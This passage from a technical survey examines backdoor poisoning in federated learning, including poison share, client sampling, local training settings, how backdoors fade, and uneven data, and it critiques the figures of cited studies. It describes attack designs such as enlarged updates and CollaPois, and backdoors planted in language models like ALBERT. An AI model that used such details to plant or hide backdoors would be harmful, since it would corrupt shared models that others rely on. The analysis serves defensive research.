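That comparison is weak. "Above 60%" and "above 70%" are lower limits, so the concentrated poison may have had the higher ASR. Zhao and colleagues also don't say which dataset and model produced the curve for evenly spread poison. Finally, the 10% may be the share of all data, as discussed earlier, rather than the share at each affected client. In that case $s$ was 10% throughout, and a single affected client would have held only poisoned examples. The evidence for spreading would then be much stronger, because the same pooled share gave an ASR below 1% when one client held all the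 poison and above 92% when it was spread across all ten.

They also searched for the lowest local rate that gave an ASR of 60%, and found that it fell as more clients were affected. This would happen even if only the pooled share mattered, because doubling the number of affected clients would then halve the required local rate. Spreading the poison across more clients helps further only if the required rate falls faster than this. The search moved in steps of one percentage point, which is too coarse to show this at low rates, since a measured minimum of 2% could mean a true value anywhere between 1% and 2%.

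Lian, Zeng and Wang's *SoK* (2026) varied the number of malicious clients and the number of poisoned images separately. The server drew ten of 100 clients per round, and the clients' data was non-IID. Over a 200-round window, malicious clients put 5 triggered images into each CIFAR-10 batch of 64, or 20 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and did not enlarge their updates. On CIFAR-10, malicious clients trained for six local epochs and clean clients for two.

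In the main experiment, going from one malicious client to four raised the ASR in every repetition of every configuration. The average gain ranged from 7.5 to 64.6 points. With 14 malicious clients instead of one, the ASR at the end of the window was 48.7 points higher for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 74.5 points higher for a small network on Fashion-MNIST. Each added client also added poisoned images, so these gains combine the effects of more poison and more clients.

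Using fewer poisoned images without removing clients had a smaller effect. When each of the 14 malicious clients used half as many, the ASR was about the same. Saturation does not fully explain this. After 100 further rounds of clean training on CIFAR-10, the attack with the full number of poisoned images had an ASR of at most 90.9%, since another attack still beat it by 9.1 points. With four malicious clients and a trigger in the image corners, using a quarter of the poisoned images lowered the ASR by about 12 points.

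These results fit a $g$ that levels off, because the local rate could fall by half with little loss. They don't prove that spreading the poison over more clients is better at a fixed pooled share. The direct test would compare one client at the full local rate with four clients at a quarter of that rate. Lian and colleagues ran both arrangements but compared each with other arrangements, to test whether attackers gain by splitting a trigger into pieces.

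### Who takes part in a round

All ten clients took part in every round of the sketch experiment, but servers with many clients usually draw a random subset. The share of poisoned clients in a round then varies around $m$. Suppose the server draws $c$ of $K$ clients, of which $mK$ are poisoned. The number of poisoned clients drawn, $M$, follows a hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(M=j) = \frac{\binom{mK}{j}\binom{K-mK}{c-j}}{\binom{K}{c}}$$

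Its mean and variance are

$$\mathbb{E}[M] = mc, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(M) = c\,m(1-m)\,\frac{K-c}{K-1}$$

Selecting clients at random leaves the average share of poisoned clients unchanged, but the share varies from round to round unless every client takes part.

Researchers often use the simpler binomial distribution, which treats each draw as independent. Syros and colleagues use it for a system with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious, where 20 clients take part in each round. The binomial probability of drawing at least ten malicious clients is 0.245, and that of drawing more than ten is 0.128. A server doesn't draw the same client twice in a round, so the exact probabilities are slightly lower, at 0.221 and 0.102.

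Syros and colleagues give a lower bound of about 0.34 for this case, which must be wrong because it exceeds the exact value. They take an upper bound on the probability that at least half the drawn clients are malicious and subtract it from one, which actually gives a lower bound on the probability that clean clients form the majority.

The binomial approximation is less accurate when the server draws a large share of the clients. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 20 malicious clients out of 50 (40%), the server drew 25 clients. The binomial distribution gives a 15.4% chance that most of those drawn were malicious, but the exact figure is 7.4%.

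Crossing from a minority to a majority of poisoned clients has no special effect under plain FedAvg, because the server averages whatever updates it receives. A majority matters for defences that treat the larger group of similar updates as honest. Without a defence, rounds with no poisoned clients may matter more, because the backdoor can fade during them. The table gives the exact probability of such a round when the server draws 10 of 100 clients.

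| Poisoned clients out of 100 | Average number drawn | Rounds with none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 58% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 47% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 40 | 4.0 | 0.4% |

The number of clients that the server draws per round matters as much as $m$ here. In the 20% runs on CIFAR-10, 10 of the 50 clients were malicious and the server drew 25 per round. The probability of drawing no malicious client in a given round was only 0.03%, so the backdoors received fresh poison in practically every round. With the same $m$ but fewer clients drawn, more rounds would be free of poison, even though the average share of poison would be identical.

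### Fixed and random participation

Many experiments avoid this randomness by deciding in advance when malicious clients take part. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, distinguished a random-sampling attack from a fixed-frequency attack, in which exactly one adversary appears at regular intervals. They matched the two by choosing the interval

$$f = \frac{1}{m c}$$

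With one malicious client in 100 and ten clients drawn per round, the adversary appears every ten rounds.

*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) justifies the fixed schedule by saying it reduces variance and makes methods easier to compare. Under random selection, if adversaries are rare, the wait until one appears roughly follows a geometric distribution. In the example, the average wait is still ten rounds, but about 12% of waits last more than 20. A fixed schedule removes these long gaps, so it can make a backdoor look more dependable than it would be under random selection.

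Other experiments include several attackers in every round. According to Syros and colleagues, the evaluation of the defence FLIP used exactly four malicious clients among the ten in each round. Random selection would produce exactly four in only 26% of rounds if 40 of 100 clients were malicious, and four or more in fewer than 1% of rounds if 10 of the 100 were.

An experiment that guarantees four malicious clients among the ten drawn each round gives the attacker far more control than four in ten suggests. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to control at least 71 of 100 clients for a 99% chance that at least four of the ten drawn are malicious. That figure comes from the binomial distribution, and 69 are enough when the server draws without replacement.

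Their second example is less convincing. They put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000, when the server draws a tenth of the clients. That is the probability that the server selects one particular client in five particular rounds. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients needs the server to select only one of them in each round, which has a probability of 67% per round and about 13% for five rounds in a row.

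Lian and colleagues tested random and forced participation. Under random participation, four malicious clients sent about 80 updates during a 200-round window. Under forced participation, all four joined every round of a 20-round window, which also gives 80 updates. Adding attackers raised the ASR under both schedules.

They also tested whether poisoned updates must come from different clients. Malicious clients on CIFAR-10 enlarged their updates and sent them in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. Every arrangement had an ASR between 90% and 98% after the last poisoned update, so the differences appeared only as the backdoor faded. After 100 clean rounds, four clients that each sent one poisoned update had an ASR 22.8 points higher than one client that sent a single update. One client that sent all four updates came within 6.1 points of the group of four, so most of the group's advantage came from the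 number of poisoned updates.

The finding also changes how to read Xie and colleagues' earlier work on distributed backdoors, which compared four attackers, each training on a piece of the trigger, with one attacker using the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues repeated a version of this comparison, and the four attackers with pieces kept an 8.5-point advantage after 100 clean rounds. But four attackers who each used the whole trigger did even better. The original advantage, which had been credited to splitting the trigger, came mainly from having more attackers.

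The share of poisoned clients therefore does not fully describe an experiment. Two studies can both report $m$ = 10% while one guarantees poisoned updates in every round and the other leaves a third of rounds clean. Lian and colleagues recommend reporting how many malicious clients took part in each round. Of the 15 papers they checked that used distributed backdoors as a baseline, four did not report the number of malicious clients, and eight did not report whether those clients were made to take part or were selected by chance.

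### TFLlib's tests at low client shares

Chen and colleagues built TFLlib to measure attacks when the attacker controls few clients and cannot choose when they take part. In its setup, the server draws ten of 100 clients per round. They tested without any defence, at "poison ratios" of 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 10%, which are apparently shares of clients. Training lasted 2,000 rounds on images and 500 on text and tables.

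The tests covered six attacks and six datasets. Two datasets contained images (CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters), two contained text (IMDB and AG News), and two contained tabular data (Purchase100 and Texas100). Only four of the attacks could run on the text and tabular datasets. These were model replacement; DBA, the distributed attack of Xie and colleagues; EdgeCase, which uses inputs that seldom occur in clean data; and Neurotoxin, which targets parameters that otherwise change little in an attempt to make the backdoor last.

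Let $W$ be the last tenth of the training rounds, over which Chen and colleagues average their scores, and let $\mathrm{ASR}_t$ be the success rate after round $t$. Their two backdoor measures are

$$\mathrm{BSA} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t\in W}\mathrm{ASR}_t, \qquad \mathrm{BSV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t\in W}\left(\mathrm{ASR}_t-\mathrm{BSA}\right)^2}$$

BSA stands for "backdoor specificity accuracy" and BSV for "backdoor specificity variance", although BSV is actually a standard deviation because its formula takes a square root. If the ASR alternates between 60% and 100%, the BSA is 80% and the BSV is 20 points. A steady ASR of 80% gives the same BSA but a BSV of zero. Main-task accuracy has a corresponding average and measure of variation over the same rounds.

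Syros and colleagues set a stricter standard for a consistent backdoor. They require ASR to exceed a threshold in every round with acceptable MTA, because an operator might stop training at any of those rounds. An attack could meet a threshold on BSA and still fail this test if ASR were too low in just one of them.

TFLlib's tests compare two conditions. In the ideal condition, clients have equal computing power, reliable connections and IID data, except in FEMNIST, which keeps its natural division by writer. In the practical condition, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9 makes the class mixtures uneven across clients, slower devices train for fewer epochs, and some updates never reach the server.

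In the ideal condition, several attacks had a BSA close to 100% on many datasets, and their results changed smoothly with the poison ratio. In the practical condition, the results depended much more on the attack and the dataset. On Texas100, EdgeCase still worked consistently, but DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin had a much lower BSA at every ratio. Several attacks reached a high BSA on CIFAR-10, IMDB and AG News, so an attacker with at most a tenth of the clients can still plant a working backdoor.

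Chen and colleagues attribute the gap between the two conditions partly to random participation. However, the settings they list for the conditions differ only in the data, the devices and the connections, and they describe random selection as part of their general threat model. If the server also drew clients at random in the ideal condition, random selection cannot explain the gap. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of uneven data, shorter training and lost updates, because all three changed together.

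### Why more poisoned clients can score lower

In the practical condition, the BSA often fell when the poison ratio rose. Chance in client selection could cause some of these reversals, especially at the lowest ratios. In the last tenth of a 500-round run (50 rounds), a single malicious client takes part five times on average, but it has an 11% chance of taking part at most twice and a 12% chance of taking part at least eight times. A run with a 1% poison ratio could therefore receive more poisoned updates near the end than its ratio suggests.

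This explanation is weaker at higher ratios. With ten malicious clients, the average number of poisoned updates in those 50 rounds is 50, and the standard deviation is about six, or roughly 13% of the average, compared with 42% for a single client. Reversals between 7% and 10% are more likely due to which clients were malicious and what data they held, or to other differences between runs.

The BSV measures variation within one run, so it does not capture differences between runs. A backdoor could be steady throughout one run and fail in the next. Lian and colleagues found that several of their attack configurations planted the backdoor in some repetitions and failed in others. They therefore compare matched runs one by one, because an average of 50% could come from ten moderately successful runs or from five successes and five failures.

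Main-task damage is another reason to distrust a high BSA. On Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes, one poison ratio gave DBA a high BSA but made main-task accuracy collapse. Chen and colleagues conclude that such an attack would be hard to hide. That high score may also be misleading, as in Xie and colleagues' MNIST test, where the shared model gave every digit the target label with or without the trigger.

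The collapse may also be weak evidence about the effect of the number of poisoned clients. Chen and colleagues give neither the local poison fraction nor the scaling of updates, so two attacks at the same ratio may have used very different amounts of poison. The results for model replacement are especially hard to interpret because it relies mainly on enlarged updates, which the stated threat model rules out. Its poor results on Purchase100 may therefore come from a version without that mechanism.

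## Local training settings and the timing of poisoning

A client's learning rate, batch size and number of local epochs determine how far its model moves before the server averages it. With a learning rate of $\eta$, batches of $B$ examples and $E$ passes over $n$ examples, the client takes about $En/B$ steps. As long as the gradients stay similar, its total movement is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\eta E n}{B}$$

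Halving the batch size has about the same effect as doubling the learning rate or the number of passes over the local data. This approximation fails when a client trains for so long that it overfits its own data, or when a high learning rate makes training unstable. Either can change both backdoor success and main-task accuracy, even if the amount of poison stays the same.

### Ten settings with the same amount of poison

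Syros and colleagues varied these three settings on CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients malicious and a poisoning rate of 1.25%. They discuss learning rates from 0.01 to 0.1, batches of 64 to 256 and 2 to 20 local epochs. These are the ten combinations mentioned earlier, which kept the MTA above 80% and the ASR above 85%.

| Learning rate | Batch size | Local epochs | $\eta E/B$ (× 10⁻⁴) | MTA | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
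| 0.05 | 128 | 2 | 7.8 | 85.08% | 96.5% |
| 0.05 | 256 | 2 | 3.9 | 86.29% | 95.8% |
| 0.025 | 256 | 5 | 4.9 | 88.33% | 94.8% |
| 0.01 | 64 | 2 | 3.1 | 87.03% | 93.9% |
| 0.025 | 128 | 2 | 3.9 | 86.65% | 92.9% |
| 0.025 | 256 | 2 | 2.0 | 82.97% | 91.3% |
| 0.1 | 256 | 2 | 7.8 | 85.55% | 91.1% |
| 0.01 | 128 | 2 | 1.6 | 84.47% | 89.7% |
| 0.01 | 128 | 5 | 3.9 | 89.04% | 86.6% |
| 0.01 | 256 | 10 | 3.9 | 87.97% | 85.6% |

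$\eta E/B$ varies by a factor of 400 across the full range of settings, but by only a factor of five across the ten combinations in the table. These ten lie near the low end, so the backdoors worked when clients' models changed fairly little between averages. The table pairs batches of 256 with learning rates up to 0.1 but batches of 64 only with 0.01, as expected if the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters.

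Across all ten rows, the correlation between MTA and ASR is only −0.26, though two of the rows fit a trade-off. With a learning rate of 0.05, batches of 128 and two epochs, the MTA was 85.08% and the ASR 96.5%. With a learning rate of 0.01 and five epochs, the MTA was four points higher and the ASR ten points lower. The third row is close to the best on both scores, with an MTA of 88.33% and an ASR of 94.8%. The differences in MTA mostly reflect how well each setting trains the main task. Measuring how much the poisoning lowers MTA would require a clean run for each setting.

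The ASR differences are also uncertain. ASR varies by 10.9 points across the table, but the two nominally identical runs described earlier, which used the fourth row's settings, differed by 8.4 points.

In the full search, Syros and colleagues found that the attack worked better with 2 or 5 local epochs than with 10 or 20. They attribute this to polarisation, in which long training fits each client's model more closely to its own data and so dilutes the backdoor signal when the server averages the models. The search recorded final scores but not the clients' updates, so it can't confirm this explanation. As mentioned earlier, a poisoned client may instead finish learning the backdoor early in the round, while training on the main task keeps changing every client's model.

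The table also contains two direct comparisons of two and five epochs. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128, training for five epochs instead of two raised MTA by 4.6 points and lowered ASR by 3.1. With a learning rate of 0.025 and batches of 256, it raised MTA by 5.4 points and ASR by 3.5. Any weakening of the backdoor therefore seems to depend on the other settings, or to begin only with more than five epochs.

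### Changing only the clean clients' settings

The search apparently changed the settings of all clients together, whereas Lachnit and Karame varied the settings of clean and malicious clients separately. They trained ResNet20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, and sampled ten clients per round. The attack began after 1,000 clean rounds and lasted 200 rounds.

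They tested four attacks: Chameleon; A3FL, which keeps adapting its trigger to the shared model; DarkFed, which trains on synthetic data; and FCBA, which divides the trigger among clients. Malicious clients could vary their own value of the same setting to raise the average ASR during the attack. The table gives the fall in the highest average they could reach.

| Attack | Clean learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | Clean local epochs from 2 to 20 | Clean batch size from 128 to 32 |
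| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A3FL | 4.3 points | 13.0 points | 3.9 points |
| Chameleon | 51.8 points | 62.2 points | 23.7 points |
| DarkFed | 41.3 points | 35.5 points | 67.3 points |
| FCBA | 32.3 points | 27.3 points | no clear trend |

FCBA enlarges its updates, and with some combinations of batch sizes this made training diverge. Main-task accuracy then fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, and the attack success rate fell to nearly zero.

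The earlier formula for the effective dose explains part of the pattern. If all clients hold equal amounts of data and make two passes over it, the 10% that are malicious have 10% of the weight. If the clean clients make 20 passes and the malicious ones still make two, that weight falls to 0.2/18.2, or 1.1%. Malicious clients can also train for longer, but in these tests that recovered only part of the loss. Lachnit and Karame think high learning rates and small batches also help the model learn general features instead of memorising a trigger.

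Some of these changes had little effect on MTA. For the first three attacks, MTA varied by less than 3 points with the number of local epochs and by less than 1 point with batch size. A clean learning rate of 0.2 gave about the same MTA as 0.05. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 lowered the ASR by 6 to 27 points, but it also lowered MTA by up to 24.8 points.

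Lachnit and Karame recommend a learning rate of 0.15, ten local epochs and batches of 32. Without any server defence, these settings reduced Chameleon's average ASR during the attack from 72.3% to at most 12.3%, even when the attacker retuned its own settings. The recommended settings also lowered average MTA over the same rounds from 88.9% to about 84.5%.

They also report that the recommended settings reached an MTA of 80% in 164 rounds, compared with 247 for common settings, and conclude that total computation hardly increases. Running a third fewer rounds saves communication, but each selected client makes ten passes per round instead of two. Over the whole period, that comes to 1,640 passes instead of 494, or 3.3 times as much local computation. It also takes 6.6 times as many steps, because the batches are half the size.

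According to the later conference version of *BackFed*, most backdoor attacks need so much training time that a server could hinder them by setting a deadline for updates. The deadline would also limit how many local epochs slow clean clients can complete.

### Poisoning before and after convergence

The timing of an attack matters most when malicious clients enlarge their updates. Suppose the server averages updates from ten clients, and one client multiplies its update by ten. Early in training, each client might move some parameter by one unit towards its best value for the main task. The shared model would move by one unit without an attack, but with the enlarged update it moves by 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 units, because it receives the attacker's movement in full and nine-tenths of a unit from the others. If the best value was one unit away, the model overshoots and the MTA drops, though later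 clean rounds bring the parameter back.

Near convergence, the enlarged update leaves the shared model close to the attacker's own. If the attacker has trained that model well on both the main task and the backdoor, main-task accuracy falls only slightly.

Liu, Hu and Shu (2022), in *Technical Report*, tested early attacks on MNIST. A malicious client enlarged its update tenfold in a single round (11, 16 or 21), when the shared model was just beginning to converge. Main-task accuracy typically fell at once and then gradually recovered. The drops were larger when clients held very different classes.

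The effect of timing on the backdoor depended on the data. When the data was split moderately unevenly across clients and the classes were balanced overall, the ordinary attack's ASR averaged 95% to 97% over the ten rounds after the attack, regardless of when it took place. When the split was very uneven (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1), the average was 52.9% for an attack in round 11 and 68.4% for one in round 21. These last results varied widely between malicious clients, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

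Liu and colleagues write that poisoning a converged model barely affects its accuracy. They attacked no later than round 21, so they did not test a model that had converged long before the attack.

The 2025 version of *BackFed* implements 14 attacks and 17 defences, covering image classification, sentiment analysis and next-word prediction. In one experiment, clients fine-tuned ALBERT, a compact language model, to classify the sentiment of tweets. After 2,000 clean rounds, its main-task accuracy was 72.69%. Malicious clients, 10% of the total, then began sending enlarged updates, and main-task accuracy immediately fell by more than 3 percentage points. It returned to normal while the attack was still running, and the attack success rate stayed above 95%.

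Poisoning a converged model can therefore still reduce main-task accuracy at first. The malicious clients had poisoned all their examples, so their updates included no training on clean tweets, and enlarging those updates probably pushed the model away from its main-task solution. Honest clients could then repair the damage without removing the backdoor, because only the trigger sentence activated it. The same attack on a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts also kept ASR above 95% with little lasting effect on the main task.

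Poisoned updates of ordinary size should disrupt the model much less than enlarged ones, since averaging limits each to its normal weight. In Syros and colleagues' poisoning-rate tests, malicious clients were present throughout training, yet the final main-task accuracy barely changed.

### How a backdoor fades

When the poisoning stops, the pooled share $s$ becomes zero. The earlier expression for the effect of one small step on the backdoor loss then reduces to

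$$-\eta\,\|g_{\text{main}}\|\,\|g_{\text{bd}}\|\cos\theta$$

When the main-task and backdoor gradients conflict, $\cos\theta$ is negative and clean training raises the backdoor loss. The loss rises faster when the learning rate is high and the main-task gradients are large, so a backdoor planted early in training should fade sooner than one planted near convergence. If the two gradients are perpendicular, clean training hardly affects the backdoor. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, describe backdoors that later clean updates dilute until they fail, but the language backdoors in *BackFed* persisted through 200 clean rounds.

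Researchers often measure durability as a lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack during which the ASR stays above 50%. In Lachnit and Karame's experiments, stronger weight decay at clean clients shortened the longest lifespan by 62% to 100%, depending on the attack. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, and training on clean examples restores the parameters that the main task needs but not those that only the backdoor uses. The stronger decay lowered the highest ASR during the attack by only 2 to 14 points, so settings with similar ASRs during an attack can have very different ASRs later.

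*BackFed*'s image experiments show that the ASR at the end of an attack is a poor predictor of durability. The attack lasted 300 rounds, and 300 clean rounds followed. These are the results under FedAvg for three kinds of trigger: a fixed pattern, rare images (edge cases), and IBA, which trains a network to generate the trigger.

| Dataset | Trigger | Average ASR, last 30 rounds of attack | Lifespan |
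| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 263 rounds |
| CIFAR-10 | Edge cases | 46.6% | 0 rounds |
| CIFAR-10 | IBA | 100.0% | 299 rounds |
| FEMNIST | Fixed pattern | 65.2% | 48 rounds |
| FEMNIST | Edge cases | 91.6% | 198 rounds |
| FEMNIST | IBA | 97.6% | 299 rounds |

The fixed pattern had a higher ASR on FEMNIST than on CIFAR-10 but less than a fifth of the lifespan. Lifespan can also be misleading. The edge-case backdoor on CIFAR-10 was already hovering around the 50% threshold, so its lifespan of zero is little evidence of how fast it faded. IBA's trigger is so disruptive that the ASR on CIFAR-10 reached up to 60% before any client had trained on poisoned data, so an ASR above 50% doesn't prove that the backdoor survived. Lachnit and Karame's formula also counts lifespan up to the last round above the threshold, so a single late spike can extend it.

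An ASR measured only in the final round depends on both the backdoor's initial strength and the time since the last poisoned update. With its original settings and no defence, Chameleon averaged 72.3% during the attack and 40.1% afterwards, and it last exceeded 50% after 312 clean rounds. Whether a study reported a strong or weak backdoor would therefore depend on how long it continued training after the attack.

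*BackFed* used one poisoning rate for the image tests, so its lifespans don't show how the amount of poison affects the decay. A simple model gives an idea of what to expect. If clean training reduces the backdoor's strength by a fraction $\kappa$ per round, a backdoor that starts at strength $b_0$ takes about

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{b_0}{b^*}$$

rounds to fall to the level $b^*$ at which the ASR is 50%. With $\kappa$ = 1%, doubling the initial strength adds about 69 rounds, however strong the backdoor was to begin with. Extra poison could therefore prolong a backdoor even after the ASR has reached its ceiling.

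The tests by Lian and colleagues fit this account, although they varied the number of poisoned updates rather than the local poisoning rate. Arrangements with similar scores right after the attack had very different scores 100 clean rounds later.

### The server's learning rate and the client pool

A server can also apply only part of the averaged update:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta_s \sum_k p_k\,\Delta_k$$

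A server learning rate $\eta_s$ of 1 gives ordinary FedAvg. A lower rate shrinks clean and poisoned updates by the same factor, so it leaves the poisoned share unchanged and slows learning of both the main task and the backdoor. If the updates stayed similar, 300 rounds at a rate of 0.1 would move the model about as far as 30 rounds at a rate of 1.

*BackFed*'s test with a fixed trigger fits this reasoning. A higher server rate made the ASR rise faster during the attack, but the model forgot the backdoor faster after it. At a rate of 0.1, the backdoor developed slowly and lasted longer. *BackFed* therefore recommends an intermediate rate of 0.4 to 0.6. By the same rough calculation, a rate of 0.5 doubles the number of rounds needed to train the main task, and a rate of 0.1 multiplies it by ten. A low rate helps against a brief attack, but if malicious clients take part throughout training,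 the extra rounds give them more chances to send poisoned updates.

*BackFed* set the rate to 0.1 in the defences that use one. If it also used 0.1 for plain FedAvg, the lifespan of 263 rounds on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to that choice.

Enlarging the client pool has no direct effect if the poisoned-client share $m$ stays the same. Adding clean clients dilutes a fixed number of poisoned ones, but the new clients need their own data. Splitting the same data among more clients leaves each with less, and Lachnit and Karame warn that this produces weak local models that overfit.

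Drawing fewer clients per round also leaves the average dose unchanged. More rounds contain no poison, but a poisoned client has more weight when the server draws one (20% among five equal clients, compared with 2% among fifty). Each round also uses less clean data, so the main-task update is noisier and training usually needs more rounds to reach the same accuracy.

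## Uneven client data and networks without a central server

Many of the experiments so far used IID data, in which every client holds roughly the same mix of classes. Real clients seldom do. Researchers usually simulate uneven, or non-IID, data by drawing each client's class shares from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter $\alpha$. Lower values make the shares less even. With $C$ classes, the probability that two random examples from one client belong to the same class is, on average,

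$$\frac{1+\alpha}{1+C\alpha}$$

For ten classes, this is 10% with IID data, 10.1% at $\alpha = 100$, 11% at 10, 18% at 1, 55% at 0.1 and 92% at 0.01. The data are therefore practically IID at $\alpha = 100$ and become severely uneven only when $\alpha$ is well below 1.

### Effects on the main task and on the poison

Uneven data can lower main-task accuracy without any attack. *An Experimental Study of Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning Methods* (Qu, Balachandar and Rubin, 2021) found this in medical imaging, where institutions differed in how much data they had, which labels were common and how they acquired images. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) attributes slow or unstable training partly to clients whose updates point in different directions.

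A simple case shows how much disagreement costs. If $N$ updates of length 1 all form the same angle $\theta$ with one another, their average has length

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\cos\theta}{N}}$$

If ten clean updates have equal length and every pair is separated by the same angle, their average is 0.94 times as long as a single update when that angle is 30°, and 0.51 times as long when it is 80°. The clean clients keep their full weight in the average, but their updates partly cancel. This helps the backdoor only if the poisoned updates cancel less.

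Uneven data also affects how much poison a client can hold. In the plane-to-horse attack of Syros and colleagues, malicious clients put the trigger on planes, and at the lowest rate the poisoned planes make up about 1.25% of a client's data. If each client can use only its own planes, about 11% of clients would have too few to reach this rate at $\alpha = 1$, and about 63% at $\alpha = 0.1$. Uneven data can also leave a few clients with most of a class, as in the sketch experiment of Perifanis and Pavlidis, where three clients happened to hold most of the circles.

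Uneven data can lower MTA even without poisoning, so the clean control run must use the same data split as the poisoned run. Matching only $\alpha$ is not enough when $\alpha$ is low, because two random draws can give the clients very different data.

### Mild unevenness on CIFAR-10 and EMNIST

Syros and colleagues tested four splits without a defence, with 20% of clients malicious and a poisoning rate of 1.25%.

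| Dirichlet parameter | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-10 MTA | EMNIST ASR | EMNIST MTA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.7% | 86.30% | 93.00% | 87.29% |
| 10 | 86.3% | 87.32% | 94.50% | 87.72% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 87.07% | 93.50% | 87.53% |
| IID | 85.5% | 87.55% | 94.75% | 87.78% |

The ASR on CIFAR-10 has no trend. It was 9.8 points higher at $\alpha = 100$ than with IID data, although the two splits are almost the same. The two nominally identical IID runs described earlier also differed by 8.4 points, so chance could explain most of the variation. On EMNIST, the whole range is 1.75 points, or about seven test images.

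MTA on CIFAR-10 was 1.25 points lower at $\alpha = 1$ than with IID data. The no-attack run used IID data, so it doesn't show how much of this drop came from the split and how much from the poison. The split is the more likely cause, since the same poisoning rate lowered MTA by only 0.01 points on IID data.

### A large fall in CACTUS

*CACTUS* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Ten clients, three of them malicious, trained a spoken-command recogniser for 20 rounds, with a cough as the trigger. Without a server, each client averaged its model with the other nine clients' models, which under plain averaging gives the same result as a server would. Moving from IID data to $\alpha = 0.1$ lowered ASR from 51.2% to 11.3% and MTA from 96.3% to 64.7%.

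Feng and Stiller conclude that uneven data weakened both the main task and the backdoor. They give no result for the uneven split without poisoning, so it is unknown how much of the 31.6-point loss in MTA the poisoning caused. It probably caused little, because the same attack lowered MTA by only 0.09 points on IID data.

Both ASR figures are also averages over nine rules for combining models, most of them designed to resist attacks. With IID data, the ASR was between 85% and 96% under five of the rules, including FedAvg, and below 2% under the other four. An average of 11.3% could mean that the backdoor worked weakly under every rule, or that it worked almost perfectly under one and failed under the other eight, so the result doesn't show how uneven data affected plain FedAvg.

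Both studies used ResNet-18, so the type of model does not explain why only one found a large fall. Network layout is also an unlikely cause, because all the clients in this test were directly connected. Several other differences between the studies could explain the result.

The task alone can't explain how uneven data affects backdoor success, because studies of CIFAR-10 disagree. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) reports that the attack success rate rose by an average of 4.86% when the data went from IID to uneven ($\alpha = 0.5$), while accuracy fell slightly. In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), a different attack became less effective as the data became more uneven.

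The degree of unevenness probably matters, since $\alpha = 0.1$ is far more uneven than anything tested in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023). The short training time could have magnified the effect of uneven data. Under FedAvg with IID data, the ASR in CACTUS was 3.7% after 5 rounds, 31.4% after 10 and 95.4% after 20. If uneven data had only halved the speed of learning, the ASR at round 20 would have been about 31%. In the experiments by Syros and colleagues, uneven data slowed learning of the main task, but the attack still caused many misclassifications.

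The CACTUS attack also depends on the malicious clients' data. It adds a backdoor term to their training loss, computed from pairs of clean and triggered recordings of the target word. When a batch has too few pairs or too few recordings of other words, the client omits the term. A malicious client with a very uneven mix of words might therefore train on the backdoor only occasionally.

### The malicious clients' own data

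Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, tested how uneven client data affects the attack success rate (ASR). They made the data more uneven by limiting the number of classes per client, and repeated each test ten times with different class mixes at the malicious clients. Half the clients in each round were malicious, and they poisoned half of each batch. As the data became more uneven, the median ASR fell and the results varied more.

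They then fixed the unevenness and changed only the malicious clients' class mix. The ASR changed substantially, and it was generally higher when that mix resembled the mix in the whole federation. To measure the difference they used the chi-squared distance,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

where $O_i$ is the frequency of class $i$ in the malicious data and $E_i$ its frequency in all the training data. In one test, attackers built their datasets from a false picture of the federation's class mix. As the distance between the false mix and the true one rose from 0 to 0.9, the ASR fell from 84% to 18% on CIFAR-10 and from 91% to 24% on FEMNIST.

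When the class mix varied, neither the number of malicious clients nor the total amount of poison had a clear relationship with the ASR. The pooled share is therefore a much weaker predictor with uneven data than with IID data, and a single run at each poisoning rate may mostly reflect which clients happened to be malicious.

### When scattered clean updates help the attacker

In *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) argue that uneven data makes poisoning easier. Their attack, CollaPois, gives every malicious client the same backdoored model, trained in advance. Each malicious client then sends an update that points from the current shared model towards the backdoored one. These updates point in similar directions however uneven the data is, while the clean updates scatter and partly cancel out.

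They derive the share of malicious clients needed to move the shared model closer to the backdoored one in a single round, assuming that the clean updates pull against the attack. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation, in radians, of the angle between a clean update and the direction exactly opposite to the attack. Malicious clients multiply their updates by random factors between $a$ and $b$. The required share is then

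$$\frac{2-\sigma^2-\mu^2}{a+b+2-\sigma^2-\mu^2}$$

With factors between 0.9 and 1 and no variation in the angle, the formula gives a required share of 34% at an angle of 1 radian (57°) and 2% at 1.4 radians (80°). The 2% figure is far too low because the derivation replaces $\cos\theta$ with $1-\theta^2/2$, which is inaccurate near a right angle. The exact cosine gives about 15%. The required share still falls as clean updates scatter, but much less than the formula implies. Moving the model slightly closer in one round also achieves less than implanting a working backdoor.

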